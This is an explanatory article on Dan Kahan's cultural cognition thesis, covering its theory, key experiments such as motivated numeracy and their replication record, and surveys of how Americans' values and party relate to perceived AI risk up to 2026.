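# Dan Kahan's cultural cognition thesis and polarisation over AI risk

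## What does the cultural cognition thesis claim?

According to the cultural cognition thesis, people disagree about danger because they form beliefs about risk that fit the values of the groups they identify with. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, developed the thesis from the early 2000s with the legal scholar Donald Braman, the psychologist Paul Slovic and others in the Cultural Cognition Project, a research group. They applied it mostly to American disputes over guns, climate change and vaccines. Whether it also describes how people judge the dangers of artificial intelligence is a newer and much less settled question.

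The cultural cognition thesis tries to explain why people's beliefs about unrelated factual questions go together. Americans disagree, for example, about whether stricter gun laws would save lives or lead to more deaths by leaving victims unable to defend themselves. The evidence is difficult and experts differ, so some disagreement is unsurprising. But *Cultural Cognition and Public Policy* (Kahan and Braman, 2006) argues that if difficult evidence were the only cause, opinions would vary at random or follow education, and a person's opinion on guns would not predict their opinion on the climate. Instead, someone who doubts that gun control reduces violence is also likely to think that global warming poses no serious threat and that abortion endangers women's health. Facts about handguns have no bearing on the climate, so something other than evidence must connect these beliefs. Kahan and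 Braman propose that it is each person's idea of a good society.

### Two older theories of risk

The idea that people choose which dangers to fear according to their values comes from the anthropologist Mary Douglas. In *Purity and Danger* (1966) she described societies whose members believed that adultery or disloyalty brought disease and natural disaster. She argued that modern people do something similar, for example when they consider shoes dirty on the dining table but not in themselves. In *Risk and Culture* (1982), she and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky applied the idea to American disputes over pollution and nuclear power. According to their cultural theory of risk, calling behaviour dangerous is a way of condemning it, so a way of life gains when its members see their opponents' habits as hazardous and their own as safe. People therefore gradually adopt the perceptions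 of risk that help the way of life they favour.

Douglas sorted ways of life on two dimensions. "Group" is how far people depend on one another rather than fend for themselves. "Grid" is how far rank, sex, age or family decides what a person may do. The theory was weakest in explaining why people hold these beliefs. Douglas and Wildavsky said that people hold them because they support the way of life. Social scientists call this kind of explanation functionalism and mostly distrust it, because a way of life cannot intend its members to believe anything.

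In Slovic's psychometric approach, psychologists ask individuals to rate hazards and look for the mental processes behind the ratings. One is the availability effect: people overestimate events that come easily to mind, so they worry more about school shootings than about drownings in swimming pools, which are more common. Another is affect, the quick good or bad feeling that a hazard sets off. These processes help explain why people in general fear some things too much, but not why, after the same school shooting, one person concludes that there are too many guns and another that there are too few. Douglas complained that Slovic's research left out political conflict. She wrote that a coalition between her theory and his "would be like going to heaven". Kahan quotes the line in *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk* and concedes that she may not have meant it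 seriously.

Kahan's group kept Douglas's two dimensions but replaced the functionalist explanation with psychological processes, in which people protecting their own standing and peace of mind come to hold the beliefs that suit their group. They also extended the research beyond the environment to crime, drugs and public health. Earlier surveys, beginning with those of Wildavsky's student Karl Dake, scored hierarchy, egalitarianism and individualism separately, so one respondent could score high on both hierarchy and egalitarianism. The theory predicts nothing definite about such a person, so Kahan's group measured each pair of opposites, such as hierarchy and egalitarianism, on a single scale.

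The cultural cognition thesis competes with two accounts that *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment* labels the rational-weigher and irrational-weigher models. In the first, the public weighs costs and benefits reasonably well over time. In the second, cognitive biases interfere with this weighing. Either model could explain why the public is right or wrong, but neither explains why it splits along the lines it does.

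### The two scales and the equation

In this research, a cultural worldview is a person's preference about how society should be ordered. The hierarchy–egalitarianism scale runs from support for ranked social roles to support for equality between groups. One item reads, "We have gone too far in pushing equal rights in this country." The individualism–communitarianism scale runs from leaving people to secure their own welfare to making it a shared duty. One item reads, "The government interferes far too much in our everyday lives." In *The Polarizing Impact of Science Literacy and Numeracy on Perceived Climate Change*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) used a short version with six statements per scale. Respondents rated their agreement with each statement on a six-point scale, and agreement with egalitarian or communitarian statements counted in the opposite direction from agreement with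 hierarchical or individualist ones.

Crossing the scales gives four combinations. The group names each combination and makes predictions about it, but the scores are continuous, so people can fall anywhere in between.

| Combination | Preferred society | Predicted to stress | Predicted to play down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualist | Ranked roles, little government interference | Dangers of restricting guns | Climate change, pollution, nuclear power |
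| Egalitarian communitarian | Equality between groups, shared duty of welfare | Climate change, pollution, nuclear power, private guns | Dangers of restricting guns |
| Hierarchical communitarian | Ranked roles, strong duties to the community | Abortion, street drugs | Dangers of compulsory psychiatric treatment |
| Egalitarian individualist | Equality between groups, freedom from interference | Dangers of compulsory psychiatric treatment | Abortion, street drugs |

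"Hierarchical individualist" can sound like a contradiction. Kahan's example is the Marlboro Man, the cowboy in the cigarette advertisements, who resents any outside interference with his ranch but presides over a wife, children and ranch hands who each have a fixed place on it.

Hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians disagree about climate change. If industrial emissions endanger everyone, the government has good grounds to restrict commerce, which individualists value. Accepting the danger also means accepting that the leaders of industry and government have failed, which hierarchists are reluctant to do. Egalitarian communitarians already suspect commerce of producing inequality and rewarding selfishness, so they give up nothing by believing that it also does physical harm.

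The same two groups oppose each other over guns, though the associations differ. Hierarchical individualists associate guns with the father, the hunter and the protector, and with courage and self-reliance, while egalitarian communitarians associate them with patriarchy, racism and distrust of strangers. Both groups fear violent crime but disagree about whether guns or gun laws make it worse, so the dispute is not between timid people and bold ones.

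To test such predictions the group uses regression, a method that estimates how much each characteristic of a respondent adds to or subtracts from an answer:

perceived risk = b₀ + b₁(hierarchy) + b₂(individualism) + b₃(hierarchy × individualism) + controls

The controls are characteristics such as education, income, race and sex, so b₁ and b₂ capture what worldview adds among people who are otherwise alike. Some invented coefficients show how the equation works. Suppose people rate climate risk from 0 to 10, each scale has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the controls contribute nothing. Let b₀ = 5.5, b₁ = −1.2, b₂ = −0.8 and b₃ = −0.3. Then:

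- A hierarchical individualist who scores +1 on both scales has a predicted rating of 5.5 − 1.2 − 0.8 − 0.3 = 3.2.
- An egalitarian communitarian who scores −1 on both has a predicted rating of 5.5 + 1.2 + 0.8 − 0.3 = 7.2.

The gap is 4 points. The product of the two scores is +1 for both people, so the interaction term lowers both ratings equally and doesn't change the gap. It does affect comparisons with the other two corners, where the same arithmetic gives 6.2 for the egalitarian individualist and 5.4 for the hierarchical communitarian. Moving from egalitarian to hierarchical lowers an individualist's rating by 3 points (6.2 to 3.2) but a communitarian's by only 1.8 (7.2 to 5.4). Cultural theory requires a term like this because it treats each combination as a way of life with its own fears, which may not be the sum of two attitudes.

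### From values to beliefs

A large b₁ would show only that worldview and perceived risk are associated. The thesis also has to explain how one leads to the other.

An activity must have a cultural meaning before people's values can affect how safe they think it is. A gun, for example, stands for self-reliance to some Americans and for racism to others. This meaning evokes a feeling, which influences how dangerous people judge the activity to be. A wish for consistency has the same effect. Kahan and Braman write that people find it comforting to believe that "what's noble is also benign, and what's base dangerous".

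Identity-protective cognition means crediting or dismissing evidence so as to keep one's standing in a valued group. A post on the Cultural Cognition Project blog classes it as a form of motivated reasoning, which is reasoning bent towards a conclusion the person has a stake in. Groups supply material help, status and self-esteem, which a member can lose by coming to believe the wrong thing. The effect should be strongest in people whose standing depends most on the activity said to be dangerous. In *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition*, Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2007) used this idea to explain why white men on average rate many dangers lower than women and minorities do. They argued that hierarchical white men have the most to lose when someone calls industry or guns dangerous.

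This motive leads people to accept new studies that support the congenial answer and look for flaws in the rest, which psychologists call biased assimilation. As a result, two groups can disagree more after reading the same balanced material. In the usual account, the bias comes from people's existing beliefs, but Kahan's group claims that a cultural predisposition is enough to cause it, even in people with no earlier opinion. The group chose nanotechnology for an experiment because most Americans had heard little or nothing about it. If the claim is right, a technology's newness does not prevent polarisation, meaning a gap in belief between opposed groups, once people start to learn about it.

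Most people can't check a claim about reactor safety or vaccine side effects for themselves, so they rely on experts. The thesis predicts that they find an expert more knowledgeable and honest when the expert seems to share their values. They also notice and remember the experts who agree with them, so each side can sincerely believe that most scientists agree with it. When like-minded people talk to each other, arguments for the majority view dominate, waverers overstate their agreement and doubters keep quiet, until a group that leaned slightly one way is nearly unanimous.

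These processes overlap a good deal. Any one of them could produce the same negative coefficients in a survey, and only experiments can separate them.

### Sensible for one person, harmful for everyone

Kahan and colleagues argue that it may be quite sensible for individuals to share their peers' beliefs about risk, because they need their peers' support more than they need to be right. They imagine a hierarchical individualist who works at an oil refinery in Oklahoma City. Being wrong about climate change does him no harm, because his vote and his purchases make no noticeable difference to the climate. But if he voices alarm about it at work, his colleagues may shun him. An English professor in Boston who calls the scientific consensus a hoax runs the same risk.

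People don't have to calculate this consciously, and being clever doesn't solve the problem. People who are good with numbers and scientific evidence are also better at finding reasons for what their group already thinks. On the Cultural Cognition Project blog, Kahan wrote that the problem arises whether people reason "fast" or "slow".

When voters all hold whichever belief is socially safe for them, they can't agree on the evidence, and policies that would protect all of them arrive late or not at all. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Risk-Perception Commons*, named this problem after the tragedy of the commons, in which herders each gain by grazing one more animal but together ruin the pasture.

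The 2012 paper presents this argument only as a "best provisional understanding" of its results, and calls for experiments to test it. Kahan's later *Climate-Science Communication and the Measurement Problem* is less one-sided, and describes people as engaging with information both to learn what scientists know and to protect their identity. The argument also applies only to beliefs that don't harm the believer if they are wrong. It doesn't cover a parent who wrongly thinks a vaccine is dangerous, because her own daughter may fall ill. Beliefs about AI include both kinds. One person's opinion about human extinction changes nothing, but a translator who misjudges what AI will do to her trade may suffer for the mistake herself, so her group should probably have less influence on that belief.

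### Worldview, party and nationality

Worldview overlaps with party but is not the same thing. In the 2012 paper's survey of 1,540 American adults, conducted in January 2010, hierarchy correlated with Republican identification at 0.48 and individualism at 0.23, where 1 would be a perfect match. The average hierarchical individualist was an independent who leaned Republican, and the average egalitarian communitarian was an independent who leaned Democratic. Party and ideology together accounted for 24% of the variation in perceived climate risk, the two worldview scales for 31%, and all four measures for 35%. Worldview therefore explained more of the variation than party and ideology did, including most of what they explained.

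Kahan and Braman explain the difference by arguing that few people have the time or interest to derive a view on nuclear waste from "liberalism" or "conservatism", but nearly everyone has a feel for authority, equality and self-reliance from daily life. In their earlier survey, party and ideology predicted opinion on most issues only among people who knew a lot about politics, while worldview also predicted it among people who knew less. Critics dispute how far the worldview scales measure anything deeper than political attitudes. If Kahan's group is right that they do, a poll that records party but not worldview tests the thesis only indirectly.

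Kahan's thesis concerns conflict within a society, whereas surveys about AI often use "cultural" to refer to differences between countries. He distinguishes his work from cross-cultural psychology, which compares whole societies, typically Asian with Western ones. The scales are American, and he suspects that they would work badly in translation, since a Swede or a Brazilian may attach no particular meaning to a statement about "welfare cheats". He also doesn't expect the same values to favour the same side everywhere, and sees no reason why hierarchists in England should feel about guns as hierarchists in the United States do. A finding that people in one country worry more about AI than people in another is therefore not evidence for or against the thesis.

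## How well has the thesis held up in tests?

Researchers had long puzzled over why white men tend to rate many dangers lower than women and minorities do. Differences in education didn't account for the gap, and even among scientists who assess risks for a living, women worried more than men. African-American men gave much the same ratings as women, which counts against the suggestion that women worry more because they are caregivers.

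For their 2007 article, Kahan and colleagues surveyed 1,800 Americans to see whether cultural worldviews could explain the "white male effect", the unusually low risk ratings given by white men. Race and sex mattered only in combination with certain worldviews, and the low ratings came from white men who were both hierarchical and individualist. According to a Cultural Cognition Project blog post, this group makes up less than a sixth of the population. The effect disappears once the analysis accounts for their extreme scepticism. Among egalitarian communitarians, for example, white men worry about as much as everyone else.

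This is good evidence that neither race nor sex directly determines people's fears, but weaker evidence about motive. Although the group had predicted the pattern from identity-protective cognition, a survey taken at one moment can't show that these men were defending their identities. They might have had more experience of guns and factories, and come to less harm from them.

### Does knowing more science help?

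A popular rival to the thesis is that the public underrates the risk of climate change because it doesn't understand the science. If so, people who know more should worry more, and opposed cultural groups should move closer together as their knowledge increases. In *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) tested both predictions on 1,540 American adults. Respondents rated the risk of climate change from 0 to 10, then answered eight questions on basic science and fourteen on numeracy, the ability to understand and use quantitative information. One numeracy question asked how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and only 12% gave the correct answer of five cents.

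Both predictions failed. Respondents with higher scores were very slightly less worried about climate change, with correlations of −0.05 for science literacy and −0.09 for numeracy. Worldview mattered far more. Hierarchical individualists gave climate change an average risk rating of 3.15, compared with 7.4 among egalitarian communitarians. As science literacy and numeracy rose, concern went up a little among egalitarian communitarians and down a little among hierarchical individualists, so the gap widened.

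The gap in perceived risk between people with opposing worldviews was wide at every level of science literacy and numeracy, and only somewhat wider at the top. In the paper's regression, the gap between someone one standard deviation above average on both worldview scales and someone one below is 2 × (0.46 + 0.30) = 1.52 standard deviations of perceived risk. Being one standard deviation above average in science literacy and numeracy adds 2 × (0.05 + 0.02) = 0.14 to that gap, and being one below subtracts the same amount. A standard deviation of perceived risk was 3.4 points on the rating scale, so the gap was about 4.7 points among people with low scores and 5.6 among people with high ones. Allowing for this widening raised the share of variation explained from 30% to 31%. These results are a serious problem for the idea that science lessons will end the dispute, but they don't show that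 reasoning ability is an important cause of it.

The results for nuclear power differed in that people who knew more science were less afraid of it in both groups, although the drop was steeper among hierarchical individualists. Egalitarian communitarians are expected to fear nuclear power, so if the knowledgeable ones had used their knowledge only to defend their group's position, they should have been more afraid than those who knew less.

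### Judging an invented scientist

Experiments can provide better evidence of causes, because researchers randomly assign what each participant sees. In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2011), Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Braman showed 1,500 American adults a fictional author with a doctorate from one leading university, a post at another and membership of the National Academy of Sciences. Participants then read an extract from his book on climate change, nuclear waste or concealed handguns. Some read a version in which he called the risk high, and others read one in which he called it low.

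People's opinion of an expert depended on his position on climate change, even though his credentials stayed the same. When he described climate change as a serious danger, 88% of egalitarian communitarians agreed that he was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert, compared with 23% of hierarchical individualists. When he played the danger down, hierarchical individualists rated him more highly than egalitarian communitarians did. This fits the thesis's prediction about which experts people trust, but explaining why they trust them is harder.

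### The skin cream and the gun ban

The group's best-known experiment asked whether people who are good with numbers read evidence more fairly or just defend their side better. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, recruited 1,111 American adults and showed each of them one small table. In one version it gave the results of a trial of a new cream for skin rashes:

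| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share that got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Participants didn't see the last column, and had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or worse than people who didn't. Most people take one of two shortcuts, both of which make the cream seem to work. They notice that 223 is more than 75, so most users improved, or that 223 is more than 107, so more people improved with the cream than without it. But 298 patients used the cream and only 128 did not, and rashes often clear up by themselves, so participants needed to compare the share of each group that improved. That was 75% of users (223 out of 298) and 84% of the others (107 out of 128), so the patients who used the cream did worse. Other participants saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped.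 In their version the cream helped, although both shortcuts suggested harm.

The other participants saw the same figures, but the rows now stood for cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns, and the columns for cities where crime had fallen or risen. Again there were two versions, one in which the ban worked and one in which it backfired.

Overall, 59% of participants gave the wrong answer. On the skin cream problem, numeracy helped and politics made no difference, and 75% of the most numerate tenth were right. On the gun ban problem, only 57% of the most numerate tenth were right, and the errors varied by party. When the shortcut wrongly suggested that the ban had cut crime, numerate conservative Republicans tended to check the data again and find the correct answer. When it wrongly suggested that the ban had raised crime, they mostly accepted it and did hardly better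 than less numerate Republicans. Liberal Democrats showed the reverse pattern. People were more likely than their opponents to find the correct answer when it favoured their own side, by 25 percentage points among the less numerate and 45 among the highly numerate.

Kahan and colleagues concluded that people use their skill selectively, when the easy answer threatens their identity. This claim rests on the difference between those two gaps, which was 20 points with a margin of error of 16, so the true difference could be as small as 4 points. Effects estimated this imprecisely often shrink in replications. The main analysis also used party and ideology instead of the worldview scales, although they report in a footnote that worldviews gave the same pattern more strongly.

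### What happened when others repeated it

Most repeat experiments have not supported the claim about numeracy. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) lists one independent team, in Australia, that reproduced the result, six that failed to and three that had mixed findings.

The number of successful replications depends on which finding has to be reproduced. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019), in *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, gave 746 Western Europeans a version of the task about immigration and used cultural worldviews to define the two sides. They report that they reproduced the effect but found no extra division among highly numerate people. Stagnaro and colleagues reasonably count that as a failure, since the extra division is the distinctive part of the claim. Reviewers also disagree about Persson,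 Andersson and colleagues (2021), who fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*. Stagnaro and colleagues class their result as mixed, while *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, a philosophical paper, lists it among the failures.

When Ballarini and Sloman reported a failure to replicate the effect in 2017, a guest author on the Cultural Cognition Project blog questioned whether their study was a convincing replication, since they had been testing a method of reducing bias. Kahan and Peters also disputed the early failures that year, arguing that small samples of easily recruited volunteers don't represent the American public well enough to reveal the effect.

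Stagnaro and colleagues designed their experiment to meet that objection. They recruited 2,355 people from a panel that represents the American population, after one of the original authors confirmed that the panel was good enough. Each participant saw the original numbers attached to one of five disputes: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the right answer suited their politics. But numeracy improved accuracy by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the answer suited their politics.

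On gun control, the result reversed the original pattern. Political bias was 19 points among less numerate people and 2 points among the more numerate, although the difference was not statistically significant. With five topics, only about 470 people can have seen each one, so the gun control result alone isn't decisive. The result across all five topics is much more precise, and problems with sampling can't easily explain it.

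The broader claim, that people misread evidence when it goes against their side, has held up better, but not in every test. Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, gave 1,114 people similar tables about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and the drug hydroxychloroquine. Few subjects were more partisan during the pandemic, so the bias should have been easy to find, but Democrats and Republicans did about equally well on all of the tables.

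### Prior beliefs without a motive

Even when people do favour their own side, they may not be protecting an identity. James Druckman and Mary McGrath made this argument about research on climate opinion in 2019. It is easiest to follow with Bayes' rule, the standard account of how evidence should change a belief:

odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a study of gun laws has a ratio of 3. Someone who gave the claim a 10% chance beforehand (odds of 1 to 9) should now give it 25%, and someone who gave it 80% (odds of 4 to 1) should now give it 92%. They still disagree, though both have reasoned correctly. Someone who distrusts the researchers may reasonably treat the ratio as close to 1 and barely change their estimate. In identity-protective cognition,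 people raise or lower the ratio according to whether the conclusion suits their group, which can look the same to an observer as these reasonable responses.

This objection applies to the experiment with the invented scientist. A person who is sure that climate change is harmless has some reason to doubt a scientist who calls it dangerous, just as anyone would doubt a geographer who put Paris in Spain. The objection applies less to the gun-ban table, because participants only had to say what the figures showed. Prior beliefs could still affect who checks their first impression, and there is a hint of this in the data of Kahan and colleagues. A participant of average politics and numeracy was 26 percentage points more likely to be right when the figures showed the ban backfiring. Kahan and colleagues suggest that many people of all political views expected the ban to fail, so they accepted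 a wrong answer when it matched that expectation.

Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tried to separate the effects of political identity and prior beliefs in three studies, published in 2021, by measuring what participants already believed about the facts. Political identity had an effect of its own, but it was no stronger among better reasoners. They did, fairly consistently, show a stronger effect of prior beliefs. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*, found something similar among 1,000 American adults. The pattern Kahan's group had reported appeared when they sorted people by prior attitude to gun control, but not when they sorted them by political identity. Their study deserves less weight than Stagnaro's because they recruited from an online marketplace for odd jobs and registered their plan only after analysing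 429 participants. They also found that drawing the figures as number lines raised accuracy by 75 per cent, whichever side the data favoured. Much of the error in this task therefore seems to come from a confusing table rather than from politics.

Stagnaro and colleagues also measured prior positions. Controlling for them reduced the effect of political identity only from 9.3 points to 8.1, and numeracy strengthened neither effect. So the critics' own experiments support part of the thesis, that people read evidence in their side's favour beyond what their stated beliefs explain. How much of this bias is motivated remains unclear. If a survey question measures prior beliefs badly, some of their influence will appear to be the influence of identity. A defender of the thesis can reply that prior beliefs may themselves result from years of identity protection, in which case controlling for them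 removes part of the effect being studied. Experiments of this kind can't settle the matter, because researchers can't assign people a political identity at random.

### What the worldview scales measure

Sander van der Linden, a social psychologist, argued in *A Conceptual Critique of the Cultural Cognition Thesis* (2016) that the thesis is a hypothesis about why groups with opposing politics disagree over a few scientific issues, rather than a theory about culture. Kahan's group would accept part of this, since they describe "cultural cognition" as simply their term for the kind of identity-protective cognition behind many disputes about risk.

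Van der Linden also disagreed with Kahan about whether people resist messages that threaten their values, as the thesis suggests they will. In his experiments, telling people that nearly all climate scientists agree about human-caused warming moved conservatives as well as liberals. Kahan reanalysed the data and replied that the message had changed people's estimates of scientific agreement but had barely changed their beliefs about the climate.

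In the 2012 survey, the scales explained some climate concern that party and ideology did not, so they are not just an indirect measure of party. *Cultural Orientation of Mass Political Opinion* reports a similar result from a survey of 1,843 Americans, in which cultural orientations accounted for attitudes to gun control, the environment, capital punishment and gay marriage after controls for demographics and left–right position.

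Climate change is a favourable case for the thesis, however. In the 2012 survey, adding the worldview scales to science literacy and numeracy raised the share of variation explained from 1% to 30% for climate change, but only from 9% to 15% for nuclear power. Some of the success with climate may also come from the wording of the questions, since agreeing that the government interferes too much in everyday life is already close to an opinion about regulating emissions. The two scales should also measure separate dimensions, but their correlation in American samples has ranged from about 0.3 to above 0.7. At the upper end, they nearly measure a single dimension, which could well be left-right politics.

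Worldview measures work less well outside the United States. Borozdina, Tumlison and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Cultural Maze*, compared 558 people in Arkansas with 1,374 in Seoul, using a rival set of questions that scores hierarchy, egalitarianism, individualism and fatalism separately. In Seoul, answers to the hierarchy questions were not consistent with one another, and worldviews predicted environmental concern less strongly than in Arkansas. *Cultural values, risk characteristics, and risk perceptions of controversial issues* (2024), a survey of 629 people in France, found that cultural values were related to perceived risk, but the relationship depended largely on the hazard. Neither study tests Kahan's own two scales, but they suggest that researchers should check that any such scale works in a new country before using it there.

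### Science curiosity

Science curiosity doesn't seem to go with wider political division. In *Science Curiosity and Political Information Processing* (2017), Kahan, Asheley Landrum and colleagues measured how much people seek out science for pleasure, partly by asking about their interests and partly by seeing whether they chose a science story over sport or entertainment. The left and right are further apart on global warming and fracking among people who know more science. But more curious people on both sides were more concerned about these risks, and the gap between the sides didn't grow with curiosity.

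The team also let participants choose between two news stories about climate change, one headlined as surprising evidence and the other as more of the same. Highly curious people tended to pick the surprising story even when it went against their politics, which would explain why their opinions don't polarise. But choosing an article doesn't show that a person's mind has changed, and the researchers measured curiosity without trying to increase it. Curious people may differ from others in ways that matter more, such as caring less about politics. Motivated numeracy also looked convincing until independent teams repeated the experiment on large samples, so the curiosity finding should remain provisional until it has passed similar tests.

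### Correlation and cause

The part of the thesis that is well supported is the correlation between values and factual beliefs. In the United States, values predict beliefs about guns and climate change, and have some predictive power beyond party, but this holds only for certain issues. McPhetres, Bago and Pennycook looked at a range of scientific topics thought to divide left from right and found very little partisan disagreement on most of them. Kahan's group expected this, since it has always said that few factual questions become badges of loyalty. But that means the thesis can't predict division over a new risk from people's values alone. A prediction also requires an account of which questions become badges.

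The causal part of the thesis is in dispute. People probably judge evidence for their own side less critically, by about 8 or 9 points in the best American experiment, but nobody has shown that they do it to keep their standing in a group. The claim that skilled reasoners are the most biased has held up worst. Surveys still find the most knowledgeable people furthest apart on climate change, which needs explaining, but when researchers give people a table of numbers, the more numerate mostly read it more accurately.

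## Are Americans divided over AI risk by party or by cultural values?

None of the papers by Kahan's group described so far measured opinion on AI. The most direct test comes from another team, O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, who surveyed 3,524 American adults in May 2021 for *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (2023). They measured individualism and egalitarianism with statements adapted from Kahan's scales, added measures of techno-scepticism and general aversion to risk, and treated all four as cultural values. Respondents said whether AI would benefit them and society, whether it should be used, whether it should be carefully managed, and whether the government should regulate it.

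Adding the four cultural values to the team's model raised the share of variation it explained in support for government regulation from 8.4% to 20.1%. The model already included demographic characteristics, political orientation and the benefits people expected from AI. For support for "careful management", with no mention of government, the share rose from 9.0% to 23.5%.

It is unclear how much of this is due to Kahan's two scales, because the model added all four values at once. One techno-scepticism statement reads "technology has become dangerous and unmanageable", so it is unsurprising that people's answers to it help predict whether they want AI kept under control. The team also didn't test the interaction between the two scales, so the results don't compare hierarchical individualists with egalitarian communitarians, the groups Kahan's predictions are about. The researchers dropped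 the reverse-worded statements after poor results in pilot surveys. They asked about benefits and policies, but not about how dangerous AI is.

The results do not fit the thesis neatly. Individualists were more supportive of using AI, as they are of most technologies, but so were egalitarians, who usually worry more than others about new technology. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that egalitarians may have hoped automated decisions would weaken hierarchies they consider unfair. This is possible and consistent with the thesis, which holds that a group's response depends on what a technology means to it. But if the thesis could explain either support or fear among egalitarians, their support does little to test it. The survey also took place eighteen months before ChatGPT's release, when most respondents had too little experience of AI for it to mean much to them.

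### Conservatives and driverless cars

Castelo and Ward (2021), in *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, ran five online studies that measured political conservatism instead of worldview. In the first, 400 people read a short introduction to AI and its dangers, then rated how risky it was to rely on AI and how comfortable they would be doing so. More socially conservative people felt less comfortable with AI diagnosing diseases or driving cars, and thought both were riskier. The effects were small. People one standard deviation more conservative were, on average, 0.13 standard deviations less comfortable with medical AI and 0.19 less comfortable with driverless cars. Conservatism alone explained between 1% and 4% of the variation in comfort.

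In the next two studies, the difference seemed to depend on what could go wrong. When 417 people rated their trust in AI for 27 tasks, conservatives trusted it very slightly less than liberals did on tasks that a separate group had judged consequential, such as flying a plane, but not on the others, such as evaluating jokes. In the third study, 502 people considered either a driverless car or a music recommender. Conservatives saw more risk than liberals in the car (0.27 standard deviations more for each standard deviation of conservatism) but not in the recommender.

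Castelo and Ward then tried to reduce conservatives' aversion by moral reframing, which means arguing for something by appealing to the values of the people who resist it. In the fourth study, participants read an argument for AI in healthcare based on either fairness (more equal access to good care) or purity (fewer diseased and infected people). Conservatism no longer predicted lower support among those who read the purity argument, mainly because liberals' support was lower with that argument, at 7.07 against 7.90 for fairness. Conservatives' average support was much the same with either argument, at 6.76 for purity and 6.51 for fairness. Only about 54 participants were conservatives, and the study could easily have missed a modest effect on them, so Castelo and Ward recruited 200 conservatives for the fifth study. They also added appeals to tradition and patriotic loyalty. Average support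 was 6.23 with the conservative argument and 6.26 with the liberal one.

This failure counts slightly against Kahan's account, in which people should resist information less when it fits their values. But the account gives equal weight to who is speaking, and here the speakers were university researchers. Castelo and Ward suggest that a trusted conservative source might do better. They also couldn't rule out that conservatives disliked the companies behind AI, such as Google and Facebook, more than the technology.

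Their own explanation is that conservatives are more sensitive to threats in general. This theory is based on temperament rather than group loyalty, and it predicts a stable difference between left and right.

### Types of worry

Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, cite Douglas and Wildavsky's cultural theory but had no measure of worldview. They analysed 5,255 American adults' answers to an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey. The survey covered six possible harms, including biased decisions, impersonation, misuse of personal information and lost jobs, as well as trust in AI and its regulation. They used latent class analysis to look for groups of people with similar patterns of answers. The largest group, 43% of adults, was mostly "very concerned" about each harm, and another 29% were "extremely concerned" about almost everything. About 18% were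 somewhat concerned, and the remaining 11% had mixed views and the least concern.

Party and ideology only weakly predicted which group a person belonged to. Republicans had 20% higher odds than Democrats of being in the most alarmed group rather than the largest one, but each step towards the conservative end of a five-point ideology scale lowered those odds by 10%. A conservative Republican and a liberal Democrat, two steps apart on the scale, therefore had almost the same odds (1.20 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.97). Sex mattered more, since men had nearly twice women's odds of being in the least concerned group rather than the largest.

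The people most alarmed about AI also saw speeding, drunk driving and phone use while driving as bigger local problems than other people did. Rafe and colleagues take this as evidence for cultural theory, but it seems a poor fit, since according to the theory, people in each way of life fear some dangers and play down others. People who worry about all of these dangers may be worriers in general, or may tend to choose the strongest answer on a questionnaire.

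### Party gaps up to 2026

Pew has repeatedly asked people whether they are more concerned or more excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. From 2021, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say they were more concerned. By June 2025 the difference had disappeared, with 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats more concerned, according to the Pew analysis reposted in prorevnews' *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). A University of Wisconsin survey in October 2025 also found only small party differences. The change in Pew's figures is a problem for Castelo and Ward's explanation, because people's temperaments are unlikely to have changed much in four years.

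Expectations about jobs began to divide by party a little later. In *The Politics of AI*, Bloom and Makridis (2026) used a large Gallup panel of American workers, who were asked how likely their own jobs were to disappear within five years because of technology or AI. Across 2024 and 2025, 14.1% of Democrats and 13.1% of Republicans thought it at least somewhat likely, a difference that could easily be chance. In a later revision, Bloom and Makridis report that a gap of 4.2 percentage points had emerged by the first quarter of 2026. Democrats were probably more worried, as in other polls that year.

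The same panel shows why a raw party gap can mislead. Democrats use AI at work more often than Republicans (30.1% against 25% were frequent users in early 2026), but the difference nearly disappears among people with the same level of education. Among people in similar occupations and industries, Democrats use it slightly less. The only difference that Bloom and Makridis could not attribute to education and occupation is the gap in expected job loss.

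Differences were larger in other 2026 polls. Axios (2026) published a Harris poll in May on whether AI would harm people's career opportunities and wages. The website The State of AI reported a June survey of 4,531 adults on whether they worried about someone in their household losing a job to AI. An Economist/YouGov poll in September covered how serious the risks of AI were.

| Date | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points | Source |
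|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | Own job likely to go within five years | 14.1% | 13.1% | 1 | Bloom and Makridis |
| June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI | 51% | 50% | 1 | Pew, in prorevnews |
| May 2026 | AI will harm my career opportunities and wages | 40% | 32% | 8 | Axios |
| June 2026 | Worried about AI job loss in my household | 61% | 47% | 14 | The State of AI |
| September 2026 | Risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 | Economist/YouGov |

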